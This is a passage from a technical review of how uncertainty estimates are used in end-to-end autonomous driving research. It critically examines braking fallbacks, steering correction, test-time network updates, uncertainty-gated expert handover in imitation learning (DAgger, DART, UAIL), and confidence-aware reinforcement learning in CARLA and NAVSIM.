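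Seven of the 100 most uncertain moments involved a collision, and nine more involved other unsafe behaviour, such as cutting into traffic or stopping for no reason. In one collision during a lane change, the sampled speeds varied and the car happened to follow a bad one, so braking might have helped. But at 1.10 vehicle collisions per kilometre, a full evaluation should contain several dozen collisions, so most happened outside these 100 moments. In one of them, EnDfuser changed lanes during a right turn and hit the car beside it. Uncertainty did not rise beforehand, so no threshold would have helped.

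### Correcting the steering

Braking can't help a car that is drifting out of its lane because of bad steering. *CARIL* (Delavari, Khalil and Kwon, 2025) used a second output of the same network to correct the steering. The network's regression head outputs a steering value between −1 and 1, and its classification head divides that range into 11 intervals and gives each a probability. The range from −1 to 1 covers only a quarter of CARLA's steering range, because larger angles were left out.

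The final steering value depends on the highest of the 11 probabilities, the entropy of all 11, and how far apart the two heads are:

| Highest probability | Further condition | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 | Regression value in the same interval or a neighbouring one | Regression value |
| At least 0.9 | Regression value further away | Average of random values from the classifier's interval |
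| Below 0.5 | Entropy above 1.5 | Regression value |
| Anything else | None | Average of random values from a normal distribution around the regression value |

For example, suppose the regression head outputs 0.05, which is almost straight ahead, and the classification head gives 95% probability to the interval from 0.27 to 0.45. The random values average near the middle of that interval, so the car's steering value is about 0.36.

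This rule barely changes the steering when confidence is low, although Delavari and colleagues present it as a correction for low confidence. It either keeps the regression value or averages random values around it, which gives nearly the same result. In their illustration, confidence drops from 95% to 47% as the car leaves its lane, and the correction is supposed to bring the car back. But at 47%, both cases leave the steering close to the regression value. The rule makes a real difference only when the classifier's confidence is high and the two heads' outputs disagree.

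The random noise in the last case is also backwards, because it can change the steering less when the classifier is more evenly split. Its variance is the variance of the 11 probabilities, which is higher when one interval dominates. If one interval has 85% and the others share the rest equally, the variance is 0.058. It is 0.037 if two intervals have 50% each, and zero if all 11 are equally likely.

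The network drove three fixed routes in Town04, ten times each with the correction and ten times without. Delavari and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance, which shows roughly how far the car's path strayed from the reference path at its worst, and the area between the two paths:

| Route | Fréchet distance, uncorrected | Fréchet distance, corrected | Area, uncorrected | Area, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
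| Straight | 1.56 ± 0.16 | 1.50 ± 0.15 | 41.6 | 32.3 |
| One turn | 7.11 ± 0.61 | 6.66 ± 1.18 | 656 | 635 |
| Two turns | 25.99 ± 36.23 | 8.93 ± 1.52 | 3,726 | 3,267 |

The claim that corrections reduce deviation by up to 50% comes from the overall Fréchet distance, which fell from 11.6 to 5.7. Nearly all of this drop comes from the route with two turns. Without the correction, the standard deviation of the distance on that route is larger than the mean, which suggests that a few drives went badly wrong. For example, eight drives with a distance of about 8 and two with a distance of about 98 would give these figures. The correction may have prevented such drives, but the difference between two bad drives in ten and none in ten could easily be chance. On the other two routes, the differences are about as large as their standard errors.

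The test didn't include a distribution shift either, because images from Town04 were part of the training data and the weather was clear noon in both training and testing. Braking was disabled, so the results don't show when the car should stop.

### Choosing the most confident version of an image

In *Visual-based Autonomous Driving Deployment from a Stochastic and Uncertainty-aware Perspective*, Tai, Yun and colleagues (2019) changed the image before it reached the driving network. They trained the network in three kinds of weather (daytime, daytime after rain and clear sunset) and tested it in heavy daytime rain. A second network redrew each rainy image in the style of the training weather. It split the image into content (such as the positions of roads and cars) and style (a list of eight numbers), then combined the content with a style from the training data.

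In Tai and colleagues' system, the car could choose between three versions of the same scene, one for each kind of training weather. For each version, the driving network output steering, acceleration and braking values, each with a predicted variance. The car chose the value with the lowest variance separately for each control, so it could combine steering from the sunset version with braking from the daytime version, which might not belong to the same manoeuvre.

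They tested the method on the hardest task in CARLA's original benchmark, 25 routes with other cars and pedestrians. The table gives averages over three rounds. The last five columns show how many kilometres the car drove between infractions, so higher is better:

| Predicts variance | Image | Success | Way to goal covered | Opposite lane | Sidewalk | Static object | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
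| No | Unchanged | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 4.60 |
| No | CycleGAN | 34.7% | 55.7% | 0.83 | 1.29 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 7.29 |
| Yes | Unchanged | 14.7% | 25.8% | 4.43 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Yes | CycleGAN | 44.0% | 66.4% | 1.44 | 2.10 | 1.22 | 0.75 | 8.07 |
| Yes | One training style | 50.1% | 73.0% | 6.91 | 3.72 | 2.46 | 1.78 | 8.17 |
| Yes | Best of three random styles | 54.7% | 62.1% | 11.66 | 3.79 | 3.03 | 0.61 | 5.95 |
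| Yes | Best of three training styles | 60.0% | 75.8% | 12.74 | 5.78 | 9.56 | 2.04 | 9.87 |

Most of the improvement came from redrawing the image, which requires no choice between actions. With the variance-predicting network, redrawing images in one training style raised success from 14.7% to 50.1%. Using three training styles and picking the action with the lowest variance added another ten points, or about seven of the 75 drives. Averaging the three actions might have helped as much, but Tai and colleagues didn't test it.

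The most confident action was not always the safest. With three random styles, the car hit another vehicle every 0.61 km, about three times as often as with a single training style. One possible reason is that the redrawing sometimes removed or distorted a car, which left the driving network confident but wrong. The network predicted aleatoric uncertainty, so its training would not have made the variance rise in such a case. Tai and colleagues ruled out Monte Carlo dropout as too slow for driving.

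The comparison between the two driving networks is less reliable. Tai and colleagues took the results for the network without predicted variance from an earlier study, and they gave their own network more time to finish each drive because it was "a little bit conservative". The extra time can raise the success rate, though it shouldn't affect the distance between infractions.

### The cost of stopping

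More cautious driving can thus improve a score when the benchmark allows extra time. On the road, an unnecessary stop delays the car and can put others at risk. At 50 km/h, a following driver who takes one second to react travels 13.9 m before braking. If both cars brake equally hard to a stop, they will collide if the gap between them was less than 13.9 m.

Braking is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the harm it causes. Let $p$ be the probability of a collision without braking, $e$ the share of such collisions that braking prevents, $C$ the harm of a collision and $c$ the harm of an unnecessary stop. The car should then brake if

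$$p\,e\,C > c.$$

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a stop and braking prevents half of collisions, the car should brake whenever the collision probability $p$ is above 0.2%. Researchers can't read $p$ from a speed variance of 0.4, so they have to find the variance threshold by trial and error. The best threshold also depends on the surroundings, because stopping in a junction is more dangerous than stopping on an empty street.

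CARLA's driving score is a poor guide here because it rewards early stops and can penalize necessary ones. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) narrowed the gap between two parked cars until nothing could pass. When the gap was too narrow, SimLingo drove on and hit the parked cars in all 12 runs, with an average driving score of 52.2. The three programs that stopped every time, including a rule-based expert, scored between 37.8 and 40.6. Hitting the cars didn't always lead to a higher score, since another program, BridgeDrive, also hit them in every run and scored only 36.1.

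Bulat and colleagues propose decision accuracy as a measure that counts both kinds of mistake:

$$\mathrm{DA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}) + P(\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked})\big)$$

A car that always stops gets a decision accuracy of 0.5, and one that never stops gets at most 0.5. Across the CARLA scenarios, the expert scored 0.74, and TFv6, the best of the six trained programs, scored 0.60. TFv6 stopped every time the gap between parked cars was blocked. But even the programs that did this rarely waited for a break in oncoming traffic before turning left, so stopping for one hazard doesn't show that a program will stop for another. For a braking rule like EnDfuser's, decision accuracy would show whether a higher threshold reduces unnecessary stops or just makes the car miss more hazards.

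Comfort scores can be misleading too. *Bench2Drive* measures comfort from quantities such as sideways acceleration, and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) finds that a bias towards standing still dominates the score. A rule that makes the car brake too often could therefore appear to make the ride smoother.

### When the fallback hardly moves

The largest loss of progress appears in a study outside CARLA. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) used NAVSIM, which scores four-second plans on recorded scenes. The base planner in the study, Hydra-MDP, scores 8,192 fixed trajectories and picks the best. When the planner's uncertainty was too high, a fallback layer replaced the chosen trajectory with whichever of 20 "safe" trajectories was closest to it. These 20 had the highest average scores across all training scenes, so they were probably slow plans that cause little harm in almost any scene.

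| Response to uncertainty | No at-fault collision | Progress | Safe time to collision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 86.5 | 93.9 | 90.3 |
| Fallback, best of four uncertainty measures | 99.6 | 13.2 | 99.1 | 65.9 |
| Updating the network (Centaur) | 99.5 | 85.9 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Human driver | 100.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 94.8 |

With the other three uncertainty measures, the fallback's progress was even lower, between 8.2 and 10.4. In NAVSIM's formula, progress makes up five twelfths of the overall score as long as the car causes no collision and stays on the road. A car that never moves can therefore score up to 58.3, only a few points less than the fallback. The fallback made the plans safer, but the car lost most of its progress.

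The size of this loss is hard to explain. Sima and colleagues' uncertainty measure caught 62.8% of failures, which they define as plans with an overall score of zero, and classified 73.6% of scenes correctly. Predicting no failures would have been right in 84.4% of scenes. These figures imply that the measure flagged about 30% of scenes. Even if the car had stood still in all of them, average progress would have stayed above 55. The fallback must have taken over far more often in the driving test, or something else reduced progress. The failure figures also conflict with the planner's overall score. If 15.6% of its plans scored zero, its average could not exceed 84.4, but the published average is 90.3. The experiment shows that a crude fallback can sharply reduce progress, but it doesn't show how much progress a well-designed one would lose.

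### Updating the network while driving

Centaur keeps the planner in control and changes its weights instead. It measures uncertainty as follows:

1. It selects 100 of the 8,192 trajectories, favouring those with high average scores in the training data.
2. It groups them into five directions: sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right.
3. It adds up the predicted scores in each group and divides by the total, so that each direction $a$ has a share $p_a$.
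4. It calculates the entropy $H$ of the five shares.

Grouping keeps nearly identical plans from being counted as disagreement. For the failure test, Sima and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.8, half the maximum entropy. An even split between two directions, such as sharp left and sharp right, has an entropy of only 0.69 and would not trigger the alarm. An even split between three neighbouring directions has an entropy of 1.10 and would trigger it, even if all three were safe.

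Centaur then adjusts the network to make the entropy smaller. With $\theta$ as the weights and $\eta$ as a small step size, it averages the slope of the entropy over the last four frames:

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial \theta}$$

The update changes only the part of the network that scores trajectories. In one scene, the planner had picked a high-scoring trajectory slightly to the left, although the others in that direction scored poorly. After the update, it drove straight ahead, which left more distance to other traffic. The method seems to work by giving such outliers less weight.

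However, the update uses no information about which direction is correct, so it can make a wrong plan more certain as easily as a right one. In one published example, it was too weak to overturn a confident mistake. On a set of especially difficult scenes, the score in roundabouts rose from 32.6 to 76.5, but the score for yielding to pedestrians and others fell from 71.6 to 59.3. The set had only seven roundabout scenes and eleven yielding scenes, so both changes are imprecise estimates.

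Updating also takes time. With a similar uncertainty measure, it increased the delay per decision from 244 to 313 milliseconds, although Sima and colleagues say a second processor could take over much of the extra work. Restricting updates to uncertain scenes reduced the delay to 280 milliseconds but also lowered the overall score from 91.8 to 91.3.

This open-loop test can't show what happens when an updated network drives into a situation that its own confidence helped create. Repeated updates might also make entropy a weaker warning of mistakes, because they train the network to lower its entropy. Sima and colleagues leave closed-loop tests to future work.

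## Can uncertainty tell the car when to ask an expert driver?

Centaur adjusts its network without information about which direction is right, but an expert driver can supply that information. *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (Cui, Isele and colleagues, 2019) used a network's uncertainty to decide when a human should take control of the car in CARLA. After training on the resulting recordings, the network succeeded in 61% of its drives through intersections in Town02, compared with 44% when control had switched at random. In a later CARLA study, however, choosing training examples by uncertainty brought almost no improvement.

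### Why copied driving drifts

In closed-loop driving, an imitation network's small errors can build on one another, so their total cost can grow faster than the length of the drive. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a network that acts 20 times per second, or 1,200 times per minute. Suppose that such a network makes a mistake in one of every 10,000 decisions and never finds its way back afterwards. In an average one-minute drive, it would then be off the expert's path for about 70 decisions. In two minutes the figure would be about 270, nearly four times as many. If $\epsilon$ is the chance of a mistake per decision and $T$ the number of decisions, the expected number of decisions off the path is at most about

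$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\epsilon \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}.$$

If the network corrected each mistake at the next decision, the total would be only $\epsilon T$, or 0.12 decisions per minute.

The quadratic formula describes a worst case. Kieto's network learned from about 3.3 hours of autopilot driving and then drove for hours without a collision, though the car was alone on the road and Kieto classifies the result as observed rather than measured. The recordings started with the car up to 25 cm to the side of its usual position, up to 50 cm ahead of or behind it, and up to 3° off its usual heading, so they may have contained some small corrections.

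### DAgger and DART

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, records what the expert would do in the places the network reaches. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as ordinary imitation with a loop added:

1. Train a network on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the network drive while the expert provides the correct action for each state it visits.
3. Add these examples to the recordings and train again.
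4. Repeat.

While collecting data, the car can switch at random between the two drivers. The expert has control with probability $\beta$, which usually starts at 1 and falls from round to round.

Learning to recover from mistakes can make the total error over a drive of $T$ steps grow with $T$ instead of $T^2$. But this guarantee depends on how much error a single mistake can add, as Prakash, Behl and colleagues (2020) explain in *Supplementary Material for Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning*. A collision ends the drive, so one mistake near a pedestrian can add error for every remaining step, and the bound is again proportional to $T^2$.

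Random switching is also awkward for a human expert. Whenever the network has control, turning the wheel has no effect on the car, so the human has to judge the right steering angle without feedback.

DART leaves the expert in control and disturbs the car instead. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, added random noise to the expert's actions so that the recordings would include corrections. In the notation of *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), the executed action is

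$$a_t = a_t^* + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_k^2),$$

where $a_t^*$ is the expert's action and $\sigma_k$ is the noise level in round $k$. DART tunes this level to match the trained network's own error. If the network's steering is typically off by 0.1, the noise should be about that large.

Laskey and colleagues tested DART on simulated walking robots and a real grasping robot. On their most complex simulated robot, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during training, while DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less reward than the expert. DART therefore spends less time in bad states than DAgger. Neither method uses the network's uncertainty about a particular scene.

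### A score for handing over control

Cui and colleagues replaced the random switching with a rule based on Monte Carlo dropout. They call their method uncertainty-aware imitation learning, or UAIL, an abbreviation that Tai and colleagues also used in 2019 for choosing between redrawn images. For each camera image, the method draws 20 steering outputs, sorts them into intervals and calculates four quantities:

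- the entropy $H$ of the shares in the intervals;
- the variation ratio $VR$, which is the share of samples outside the most common interval;
- the temporal divergence $TD$, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current shares and those of the previous frame;
- the spread $SD$, which is the average distance from the most common value.

The uncertainty score combines them:

$$U = \big(TD \cdot H \cdot VR + \lambda\, SD\big)^2$$

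The constant $\lambda$ brings the two terms to a similar size. Cui and colleagues multiplied the first three quantities because each was noisy on its own. They scored the throttle separately and added 0.6 times that score to the steering score.

The product of entropy, variation ratio and temporal divergence can be zero even when the samples disagree. Suppose 18 samples steer left and two steer right, and in the next frame the split is 10 to 10. The entropy is then 0.69, the variation ratio 0.5 and the temporal divergence 0.51, so their product is 0.18. If the samples remain evenly split in the following frame, the disagreement is as large as before, but the temporal divergence and the product are zero, and only the spread still contributes to the score. The divergence is also infinite if a sample falls into an interval that was empty one frame earlier, and the published formula doesn't show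 how to avoid this.

The method adds up the scores over a short time window, so one noisy frame is less likely to trigger a handover. The human has control when the sum exceeds a threshold, and the network drives otherwise. Cui and colleagues don't give the window length or the threshold.

In Cui's method, the human has to steer the whole time, because the algorithm stores the human's action for every frame, even while the network is driving. Uncertainty determines who controls the car, not how many labels the human provides. The method can still make an hour of human driving more useful. AdaRIP, by contrast, collects an expert's plan only when its uncertainty is high.

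### Predicting infractions in Town02

Before collecting new data, Cui and colleagues tested whether the score rises before an infraction. They let an existing network, trained on two hours of human driving in Town01, drive in Town02 in familiar and new weather. Collisions, crossing into the opposite lane and driving onto the curb counted as infractions. The network and CARLA ran on the same computer, which limited the test to about three frames per second. At 40 km/h, a car travels 3.7 m between frames.

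Uncertainty may rise some time before an infraction, so the researchers had to decide how early an alarm could come and still count as correct. They used time buffers of 3, 5 and 10 frames. An alarm is a true positive if an infraction follows within the buffer and a false positive otherwise. The 3-frame buffer lasts about one second and the 10-frame buffer about 3.3 seconds.

A longer buffer turns false positives into true positives without any change in the alarm. It can even make a useless alarm look informative. Suppose an alarm goes off at random in 10% of frames, and one alarm anywhere in the buffer is enough to count an infraction as predicted:

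| Buffer | Approximate time | Infractions "predicted" by the random alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 frames | 1.0 s | 27% |
| 5 frames | 1.7 s | 41% |
| 10 frames | 3.3 s | 65% |

Cui and colleagues don't say whether they counted frames or whole infractions, so the size of this effect in their test is unknown. A buffer also sets no minimum warning time, so an alarm one frame before impact counts as a true positive, although a human could hardly take over in that third of a second.

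In all three ROC plots, Cui and colleagues found that the combined score predicted infractions better than the spread of the steering or throttle outputs alone, though they don't give the areas under the curves as numbers. The curves also differed between following a lane, turning left, turning right and going straight, so a single threshold would produce different true alarm rates for different manoeuvres.

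These curves are harder to apply to ordinary driving because Cui and colleagues kept only cases in which the network had already committed at least one infraction. This gave them enough failures to study but left out the routes that the network handled well, where unnecessary handovers would be most annoying. The false alarm rate on those routes could be higher or lower. Precision would almost certainly be lower if they were included, because they contain few or no infractions to predict.

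The score hardly changed in new surroundings. Cui and colleagues recorded 9,600 frames in each of five conditions, and the average of the median scores was 0.788 in Town01 and 0.820 in Town02. Part of this gap comes from a recording without traffic, which they made only in Town01, and excluding it raises the Town01 average to 0.800. The score varied more with the type of manoeuvre. In Town01 with traffic and familiar weather, the median was 0.739 for following a lane and 0.854 for turning right.

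### Twelve human drivers

For the main experiment, Cui and colleagues asked 12 people to drive in Town01 with a steering wheel under three conditions. The drivers provided two hours of data for each:

- **Random switching:** the network had control 40% of the time, at random.
- **Random noise:** every five frames, the car's heading received a random disturbance of up to 30°.
- **Uncertainty switching:** the network drove until its uncertainty score was too high.

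The first two are one-step versions of DAgger and DART. They leave out DAgger's repeated rounds and DART's noise tuning, so the experiment doesn't compare uncertainty switching with the full version of either method.

The researchers also tested whether uncertainty could select useful examples from existing recordings. They started with a small set and added either randomly chosen files or the files with the highest total uncertainty. Both selections had the same size as the three new datasets. They then tested each trained network on a benchmark of left turns, right turns and straight crossings at intersections:

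| Training data | Infractions while collecting | Success, Town01 | Success, Town02 | km per infraction, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set only | – | 41% | 24% | 0.56 |
| Plus random files | – | 52% | 34% | 0.47 |
| Plus most uncertain files | – | 68% | 51% | 0.67 |
| All existing recordings | – | 55% | 40% | 0.55 |
| Plus random switching | 20.1% | 58% | 44% | 0.47 |
| Plus random noise | 19.5% | 73% | 51% | 0.51 |
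| Plus uncertainty switching | 13.8% | 74% | 61% | 0.63 |

Choosing files by uncertainty rather than at random raised the success rate by 16 points in Town01 and 17 points in Town02. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because it involved no new driving. The network trained on files chosen by uncertainty even did better than one trained on all the recordings. Cui and colleagues suggest that the full set mixed several driving styles, so more data did not necessarily improve the driving.

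But uncertainty may have helped mainly by finding turns. The uncertainty score was higher on turns, and the benchmark tested only intersections. Selecting files with many intersections might have produced the same gain without any uncertainty estimate.

Uncertainty switching also beat random switching by 16 and 17 points. Its advantage over random noise was only one point in Town01 but ten in Town02. Cui and colleagues don't report the variation between retrained networks, which can be large. When Prakash and colleagues trained one imitation network with five random seeds, its success rate had a standard deviation of 3.4 points around a mean of only 14.6%. The one-point difference in Town01 therefore means little, and repeated training runs are needed to confirm the ten-point difference in Town02.

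With uncertainty switching, the infraction rate during data collection was about 30% lower than in the other two conditions. This matters if data collection moves to real roads, but the size of the reduction depends on the settings. Noise of up to 30° is a strong disturbance, and Cui and colleagues chose the highest levels of noise and random switching that experienced drivers could handle. They also don't report how often the network had control under uncertainty switching. If it drove less than 40% of the time, that could explain part of the difference.

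The drivers didn't find any condition significantly harder than the others, which Cui and colleagues take as evidence of equal effort. But with only 12 people, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Opinions on uncertainty switching fell into two groups, and the researchers say they would need to study the drivers' experience with cars and video games to explain the split.

### When braking errors are a better guide

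In the main paper, *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*, Prakash and colleagues tested several ways to choose examples for DAgger. The expert was a program with access to the simulator's true state, so no person had to label the examples. In each round, an imitation network trained on 10 hours of recordings drove for about 15 hours. The researchers kept about two of those hours in the first round. With the same threshold, they kept fewer frames in later rounds as the driving improved.

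For the uncertainty version, they ran the network 100 times with dropout and kept frames whose variance exceeded a fixed fraction of the highest variance. Another version kept frames in which the network's braking differed most from the expert's. The table gives success rates in dense traffic:

| Frames added | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
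| None | 36% | 40% | 18% | 24% |
| Highest dropout uncertainty | 39% | 36% | 23% | 27% |
| Largest braking error | 50% | 57% | 33% | 26% |
| Largest error on all controls | 50% | 48% | 30% | 28% |
| Intersections and turns | 55% | 51% | 33% | 23% |

Averaged over the four conditions, choosing frames by uncertainty raised the success rate by about two points, compared with 12 for choosing braking errors and 11 for choosing intersections and turns. The intersection-and-turn rule uses only the navigation command, so its gain supports the suspicion that Cui's filter may have worked by finding turns.

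Prakash and colleagues report that the uncertainty filter found frames in which the expert braked, but chose so many of them that the network learned to brake too often and ran out of time. The benchmark may explain part of the network's low success rate. Its time limit is based on an average speed of 5 km/h, with no allowance for red lights or traffic jams, and running a red light does not count as a failure. When the researchers let the expert ignore red lights, its success rate rose even though it had more collisions. The comparison of selection rules gives only success rates, so a network trained on uncertain frames could have been safer than that figure suggests.

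Calculating braking error requires the expert's action in all 15 hours of driving, including the 13 hours of frames that the researchers then discarded. With human experts, an uncertainty filter could select frames before labeling, so the experts would label only two hours. Braking error is the better filter when labels require no human work, as in this experiment, but the results don't show which filter gives more improvement per hour of human work.

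Choosing which frames to add improved driving in the training conditions but not in new weather. After three rounds, ordinary DAgger, which added two hours of unselected data per round, succeeded in 36% of drives in the training conditions and 38% in new weather. Adding frames with large braking errors raised success to 57% in the training conditions but lowered it to 27% in new weather. Prakash and colleagues therefore kept the dataset at 10 hours by removing random older frames whenever they added new ones. With this replay buffer, success rates were 58% in the training conditions and 54% in new weather. Their final method selects frames by braking error, not by an uncertainty estimate, although they describe the buffer as focusing on regions of high uncertainty.

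Prakash and colleagues also ran DART with its noise tuning. It reached 50% in the training conditions and 37% in new weather, about the same as simple hand-designed steering disturbances, which reached 45% and 39%. Their own method reached 62% and 60% when its initial recordings included the hand-designed disturbances. Steering noise teaches a network to return to its lane, but it rarely creates situations where the car has to brake for a pedestrian.

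### Replacing dropout with variational inference

*Uncertainty-Driven Data Aggregation for Imitation Learning in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang and Wang, 2024) combines the replay buffer with an uncertainty-based handover. It estimates uncertainty with mean-field variational inference in six layers that receive the image features. The expert takes over when the uncertainty exceeds its mean plus one standard deviation, and the algorithm adds those states to the training data. It also adds scenes with intersections, turns or pedestrians, and moments when the car would hit the vehicle ahead within 2.4 seconds if neither changed speed.

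They compared the methods in dense traffic in a new town and new weather:

| Method | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without added data | 5.4 | 14.4% |
| Cui's method | 7.4 | 16.4% |
| Dropout in the newer framework | 9.8 | 17.4% |
| Prakash's method | 21.1 | 27.8% |
| Variational uncertainty | 27.9 | 34.8% |
| Variational uncertainty and selected scenes | 30.1 | 36.7% |

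The variational version scored 32% higher than Prakash's method and completed more of the route, so its higher score did not come from stopping early. But the two methods differ in who drives during data collection as well as in how frames are selected. Prakash's method has the network drive throughout, while the variational version hands control to the expert when uncertainty is high, which prevents long recordings of a car stuck on the sidewalk. Wang and Wang found that even the expert often couldn't recover from such positions. The handover may therefore account for much of the improvement, regardless of which frames the algorithm selects afterwards. They include no version that hands over or selects frames at random, so the gain over random selection is unknown.

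The low score for dropout is also puzzling. Wang and Wang say the dropout version differs from their own only in how it estimates uncertainty, yet its driving score is about a third of theirs. The published spread of two or three points comes from repeating the test drives, not from retraining the networks, so some of the gap may be due to chance differences in training.

Wang and Wang claim that variational inference gives better-calibrated uncertainty than dropout, but they did not measure calibration. They measured three other things:

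- **Ranking:** the variational score had a larger area under the ROC curve when predicting infractions, but an estimate can rank well without being calibrated.
- **Stability:** the average uncertainty settled after about 10 samples, while the dropout estimate still fluctuated. A stable estimate can be consistently wrong.
- **Expert use:** the share of time with the expert in control fell faster than with dropout. A network that is overconfident would also ask for less help.

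These results support using variational inference as an alarm, but not the claim about calibration. The paper says it focuses on data uncertainty, its term for aleatoric uncertainty, because estimating model uncertainty takes too much computation. More training data would not remove aleatoric uncertainty, so it is an odd basis for choosing which data to add. In practice, the entropy the paper defines includes both data and model uncertainty.

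Wang and Wang don't give the total number of expert labels, but their threshold, the mean uncertainty plus one standard deviation, gives a rough estimate of the expert's share of frames. If uncertainty is normally distributed, about 16% of frames exceed the threshold. The algorithm recalculates the threshold after each round, so the share can fall below 16% while uncertainty is decreasing. Once uncertainty stops decreasing, the share should return to about 16%, however well the network drives. This could happen soon, because average steering uncertainty on ordinary lanes fell from 0.597 to 0.467 over three rounds and was 0.468 after the fourth.

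The uncertainty estimates also missed some important scenes. With the variational handover alone, the car ran 1.56 red lights per kilometre, compared with 1.32 with Prakash's method. Wang and Wang attribute the higher rate to unstable uncertainty estimates near traffic lights, which occupy only a small part of the image. Adding the selected scenes lowered the rate to 0.94.

### When should the requests stop?

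No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Cui's comparison with human drivers in CARLA. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) examined a related problem in the MetaDrive driving simulator. On a simple road with traffic cones and a roadblock, the uncertainty-based method Thrifty-DAgger asked for help almost continuously during the first 2,000 training steps. After 4,000 steps, it still asked for help near the obstacles, while a car with a learned rule for requesting help reached its goal alone. This small test was designed to illustrate the difference, but it shows that uncertainty can remain high after the driving has improved.

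One remedy is to limit the requests directly. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines uncertainty with a budget for expert advice and a cooldown period between requests. Another remedy is to let the human decide when to take over, as in a variant called HG-DAgger. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), such methods tend to work well in practice, although long periods of human control can take the system far from the states the network would reach by itself. The human can also step in when the network is confidently wrong, but must watch the road constantly to do so.

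## How do reinforcement learning agents use uncertainty?

A reinforcement learning agent learns from the results of its own driving, without an expert to label its decisions. It must estimate how well each action will turn out, and this estimate is unreliable in situations it has rarely met. In *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a learned policy could make left turns in CARLA only when enough of its ten networks rated its action above that of a rule-based planner. During training, the share of successful turns rose from 67.2% to 94.8%. In a 2025 CARLA study, an agent that received a signal whenever its perception was faulty drove faster than one without the signal but finished fewer runs.

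### Why rarely tried actions look good

The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ the action and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. A network estimates $Q$ from past drives, and its epistemic uncertainty is high in situations that those drives rarely reached.

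The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate, which favours actions it knows little about. Suppose it has tried one way of crossing a junction 400 times, with a success rate of 80%. It has also tried five other ways four times each, and each of these really succeeds 60% of the time. Any one of the five has a $0.6^4 = 13\%$ chance of a perfect record so far. The chance that at least one of them does is

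$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^5 \approx 50\%.$$

In half of these cases, the agent therefore prefers an action with an estimated success rate of 100% but a true rate of 60%. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest one introduces bias.

In ordinary training, the agent corrects this mistake by trying the action again and failing. Until then, the error can spread, because the usual training target for a value includes the highest estimate at the next step:

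$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

An overestimate in one situation $s'$ thus raises the value of every action that leads there. A common remedy, which Huang and colleagues use, is to train two value networks and take the lower estimate. If the two networks in the example had learned from separate attempts, the chance that both overrate the same action would fall from 50% to about 8%. Networks that learn from the same lucky attempts share the error, so the real improvement is smaller.

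During training, an agent learns whether uncertain actions are good by trying them. *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Uddin, Raza and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to control this exploration in an agent tested in CARLA 0.9.15. Exploration is dangerous in traffic, so the methods below try to suppress it.

### Letting the learned policy act only where it beats the rules

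One approach is to keep a rule-based planner in charge by default. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) let the learned policy take over only when the rule-based planner seems to be having difficulty and confidence in the learned policy is high. They wanted even a poorly trained policy to reliably improve the driving.

According to Zhou and colleagues, this earlier work estimated confidence with the central limit theorem, which makes the average of $n$ independent results roughly normal, with a variance that shrinks as $1/n$. If the learned action has an average result of $m_1$ and a standard deviation of $s_1$ over $n_1$ attempts, and the rule-based action has $m_0$, $s_0$ and $n_0$, then the confidence that the learned action is better is about

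$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the rule-based action has succeeded in 70 of 100 attempts:

| Record of the learned action | Estimated advantage | Confidence that it is better |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 10 points | 71% |
| 80 of 100 | 10 points | 95% |
| 5 of 5 | 30 points | Over 99.9% |

The method works as intended in the first two rows, where the same advantage counts for more when more data supports it. It fails in the last row because five identical results have a standard deviation of zero, so the formula treats the learned action's success rate as known exactly. A Bayesian calculation that starts with all success rates equally likely gives about 88%. A method like this therefore needs a minimum number of attempts as well as a confidence threshold.

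A later version, *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), has the more ambitious goal of continuous improvement, which means that further training with data the car collects as it drives either improves the current performance or leaves it unchanged. More training can make an ordinary reinforcement learning policy worse.

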